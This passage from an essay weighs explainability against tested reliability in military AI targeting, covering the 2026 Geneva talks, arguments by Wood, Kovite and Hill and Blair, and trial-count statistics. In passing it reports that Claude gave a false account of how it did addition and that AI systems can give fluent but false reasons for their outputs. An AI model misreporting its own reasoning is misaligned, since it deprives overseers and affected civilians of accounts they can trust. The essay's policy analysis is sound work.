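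The United Nations transcript shows that Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the loss that afternoon. The United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph, and Israel agreed, objecting especially to the word "traceable". Turkey complained that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a learning system, and Pakistan replied that it was not asking for that. A speaker from Nottingham University suggested defining explainability as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. A force could meet that definition largely through testing, without an accurate account of how the weapon reached any one decision.

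The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Turkey had said it would join on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. Presenting the report the following week, in den Bosch said its safeguards rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. His summary, recorded in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, did not mention explainability. At the same meeting, Austria warned that another mandate only to hold discussions would not settle the remaining disputes, while Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

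The review conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. States did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The word "explainable" could therefore return to the text, but no treaty on autonomous weapons requires explainability yet.

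### Why reliability might be enough

Wood would probably not object to the word's absence. He argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and that training can teach this without teaching why. A crew that knows an anti-tank munition mistakes tractors for tanks will keep it away from farmland, and gains little from learning which sensor causes the error. He also worries that people may think a system makes fewer mistakes simply because it explains itself. The experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong advice support this worry.

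His argument assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems cautiously, accepting missed targets to avoid marking civilians. A staff that has to produce a long target list by morning may instead set them to risk marking civilians rather than miss targets. The argument also fits weapons with a narrow task, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, better than software that ranks thousands of buildings.

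In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still dispute why lithium steadies moods. London concluded that medicine should ask first for careful evidence that a system works for a stated purpose, and worry less about how it works.

Convincing reasons have misled doctors too. In the 1980s many gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often preceded death. A large trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

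But this example shows how much London's argument depends on good trials. Researchers could assign patients at random and compare deaths. A force can seldom do anything similar in a war, and an enemy, unlike a disease, can learn of the results and change its tactics in response.

### The handler and the dog

A soldier might also learn a system's limits by working with it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers begin by treating an opaque system as a handler treats a working dog. A handler can't say how a bomb-detection dog recognises explosives, but after long training together, the handler knows what distracts the dog and when it is too tired to be reliable. The handler also remains responsible for what the dog does, and Wood thinks giving soldiers the same role would make responsibility for AI easier to trace. He wants people eventually to regard such systems as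 collaborators.

Wood also warns against conflating trust in a system's performance with moral trust, a distinction based on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. A system could reliably guide weapons into enemy vehicles without ever taking account of nearby civilians. Another might strike less often because its designers made it hold back when civilians were close. The second would do worse in a test that counted successful strikes, even though the law often requires that restraint. A claim of reliability therefore means little until someone defines what counts as a failure.

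The comparison with a dog suits a drone that the same crew flies for a year better than it suits Maven. A monthly software update can change a system so much that its operators are effectively working with a new one. A bomb-detection dog's team can usually investigate its signal and learn whether it was right, but a force may never learn who was in a building that it destroyed. An AI system can also give a fluent but false reason for its output, which a dog can't do.

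### People explain themselves badly too

Molly Kovite, a lawyer at the American Red Cross and in the US Army Reserve, questions the assumption that human decisions are easy to explain. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They gave many reasons, such as liking the box, but none mentioned the word pairs. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly left them with the wrong picture. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

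Kovite finds the same weakness in the US attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed about 40 civilians. The crew was meant to hit a similar building nearby. A crew member asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The soldier on the ground replied by repeating the assumption he had been asked to check, which was that the nine people there were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound.

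Kovite supports explainable AI because it might give truer accounts than people do, though it may seem unfair to demand better reasons from software when armies accept ones like this from soldiers. Language models don't yet give such accounts, as Claude's false description of how it did addition showed. But her comparison with people is still a useful corrective, because an opaque system often replaces a tired officer rather than a perfectly rational one.

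An officer and an AI model still differ in ways that matter after a mistake. An investigator can question an officer's colleagues, and a court can punish the officer. One officer's bad habit affects only the decisions that officer makes, while a flaw in a widely used model can affect every target on every list.

### What a reason adds to a test score

A system can do well on a test for the wrong reason. In the 1990s American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a more readable model, trained on the same records, produced the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The records did show this, because hospitals had sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, but sending those patients home could have killed them.

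Rich Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed. More tests on the same records would only have confirmed the pattern. Defenders of testing can fairly reply that the researchers had tested the wrong thing, because they measured how patients fared with hospital care rather than without it. But the researchers discovered this mistake by reading a rule. Much of the support for Rudin's case for readable models comes from examples like this.

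Military records could contain a similar flaw. If staff had listed most of the people killed in past strikes as fighters without checking, a model trained on those records could score very well by repeating the staff's assumption.

A reason also lets people dispute a particular decision. Suppose a system marks a clinic as a target because an old entry lists the building as a barracks. An officer who knows only that the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time can't tell whether this decision is one of the errors. If the officer learns that the decision rests on the old entry, a lawyer or a colleague who knows the town can object. This only works if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the system's actual basis for the decision.

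Accountability works in a similar way. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI involved. Lyngaas adds that commanders or their advisers have to know where the intelligence comes from. A good test record would help a commander show that relying on the system was reasonable, but it would help much less if the screen had also shown that the evidence was eight years old. Explanations can therefore be used as evidence against the people who receive them, which could make some forces less eager to have them.

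In a 2025 book, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes military AI as a "double black box" because an opaque algorithm operates inside a security establishment that already hides much of its work. Legislators, courts and the public struggle to find out what the military did, and with AI, even officials with full access may be unable to tell them why.

An explanation can show how an AI system reached a decision, but only to people who are allowed to see it. If a ministry classifies the explanation, a cleared inspector or a parliamentary committee might still learn from it, but the public will not. Secrecy limits test results in the same way. If a ministry announces a failure rate of 0.1 per cent without disclosing which cases it tested or what it counted as a failure, outsiders cannot check the figure.

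### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a ministry wants to rely on testing alone. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers conventionally look for the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred such trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Any failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim.

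| To show a failure rate below | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% | about 29,960 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which is low for most purposes, would mean 13 failures over the Iran war's 13,000 strikes. To show that the expected number of failures was below one, testers would need about 39,000 trials without a failure.

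Software can classify 3,000 stored images in minutes, but finding 3,000 new cases and establishing the right answer for each takes much more work. If each trial requires flying a weapon, 3,000 trials at ten a day would take 300 days. In principle, engineers have to start the count again whenever they change the system, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the results. A force that replaced its model every month would need about 100 new verified cases a day.

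The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the system tends to get all the images of a site right or all of them wrong, 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 sites, may provide little more information than 30 images. In that case, the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

Finally, the trials have to resemble the cases in which the force will use the system, and war makes this difficult. If 60 of the 3,000 test sites had changed use, as the clinic had, and the system got them all right, a failure rate of up to 4.9 per cent would still be possible for such sites. If they made up 20 per cent of a wartime target list, they could account for about ten wrong marks per 1,000 targets, although the full test suggested no more than one.

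An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for cases the system gets wrong. Random trials estimate how often a system fails on average, but an enemy who discovers that it ignores vehicles under blue tarpaulins will use them to hide its vehicles. Jamming, smoke and damaged sensors also change the operating conditions, often in ways nobody has recorded before.

The delegates in Geneva also disagreed about simulations. The United Nations transcript shows that Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to ask for *realistic* simulations, while Britain wanted simulations only when necessary. A simulator can run thousands of trials in an afternoon, but they measure only the failure rate in the simulator. If its designers didn't include schools inside old military compounds, the trials can't show whether the system would fail on them.

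Explanations can make such testing more efficient. If an explanation shows that a launcher classifier relies on concrete pads, engineers will learn more from testing it on fifty images of launchers in woods than on another 3,000 from the same bases. Testers can use a faithful explanation of a few cases to decide where to look for failures, then run tests to measure how common those failures are.

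Tested reliability is the best substitute for explanation when the task is narrow, the target has a distinctive physical signature, and nobody would have time to read an explanation, as when a ship defends itself against incoming missiles. The Patriot accidents of 2003 showed that even in missile defense, a system can fail in conditions its testers didn't expect. Reliability is a weaker substitute when an AI system lists buildings to attack, because that task has almost none of these three features.

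### A plan that nobody understands

Commanders may face a harder choice when an AI proposes a whole campaign plan. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, compare such a plan to General Grant's plan to take Vicksburg in 1863 by marching into enemy territory without a supply line. General Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill, of the US Army War College, and Blair, an army officer, expect an AI's most creative plans to be the hardest to understand. An explanation might only be a comforting story, and a staff at war would have no time to check it. But hesitation also has drawbacks. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's reasoning.

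Hill and Blair would therefore rely on agreement between AIs instead of explanation. Artillery crews fire only when independently calculated aiming data match. Similarly, several separately developed AIs would analyse the same problem, and only plans they agreed on would reach the commander. People would investigate disagreements.

This could catch many ordinary mistakes, but Goel and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same ones. Artillery crews also have the advantage of working from well-understood physics and seeing where the shell lands. And only one system may find a brilliant plan of the kind Hill and Blair want to exploit, so a rule that requires several systems to agree could discard it, as it could discard Grant's plan in favor of Sherman's.

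Their other main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that experts first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had practised on a huge number of games, each with fixed rules and a clear winner. Nobody has a record of 3,000 comparable invasions, so a campaign plan that "tests well" has only done well in simulations. Sherman also knew Grant and could argue with him.

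A commander can at least ask how much the simulation has to be trusted for the plan to be worth the risk. Say the opaque plan succeeds in 80 per cent of simulated campaigns and the staff's own plan in 70 per cent. If the simulation is badly wrong about the enemy, the staff put the chances at 30 per cent for the opaque plan, which depends on the enemy reacting in a particular way, and 60 per cent for their own. With *q* as the probability that the simulation is sound, the opaque plan is better only if

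0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.7*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must exceed 0.75. These figures are invented, and real staffs would have to guess at theirs. But the exercise moves the argument from whether the plan looks strange to whether the simulation deserves 75 per cent confidence, and intelligence officers can investigate that.

The commander can also carry out the plan in stages. Before the first move, the staff would write down what the AI predicts, for example that the enemy will withdraw from a river crossing within two days. If the enemy stays, the commander calls off the remaining stages while that is still possible. This wouldn't work for a plan whose success depends entirely on the first day.

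A commander can see what a plan involves without knowing why it works. If the plan sends a brigade along an unlikely road and fails, the commander's own troops may suffer most of the harm, and commanders have always had to take such risks. But if the plan includes destroying a particular building, the commander needs a reason for that particular strike. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the anticipated advantage. A high score for the whole plan does not show what destroying the building would achieve. If nobody on the staff can explain that, the commander should remove the strike and run the plan again.
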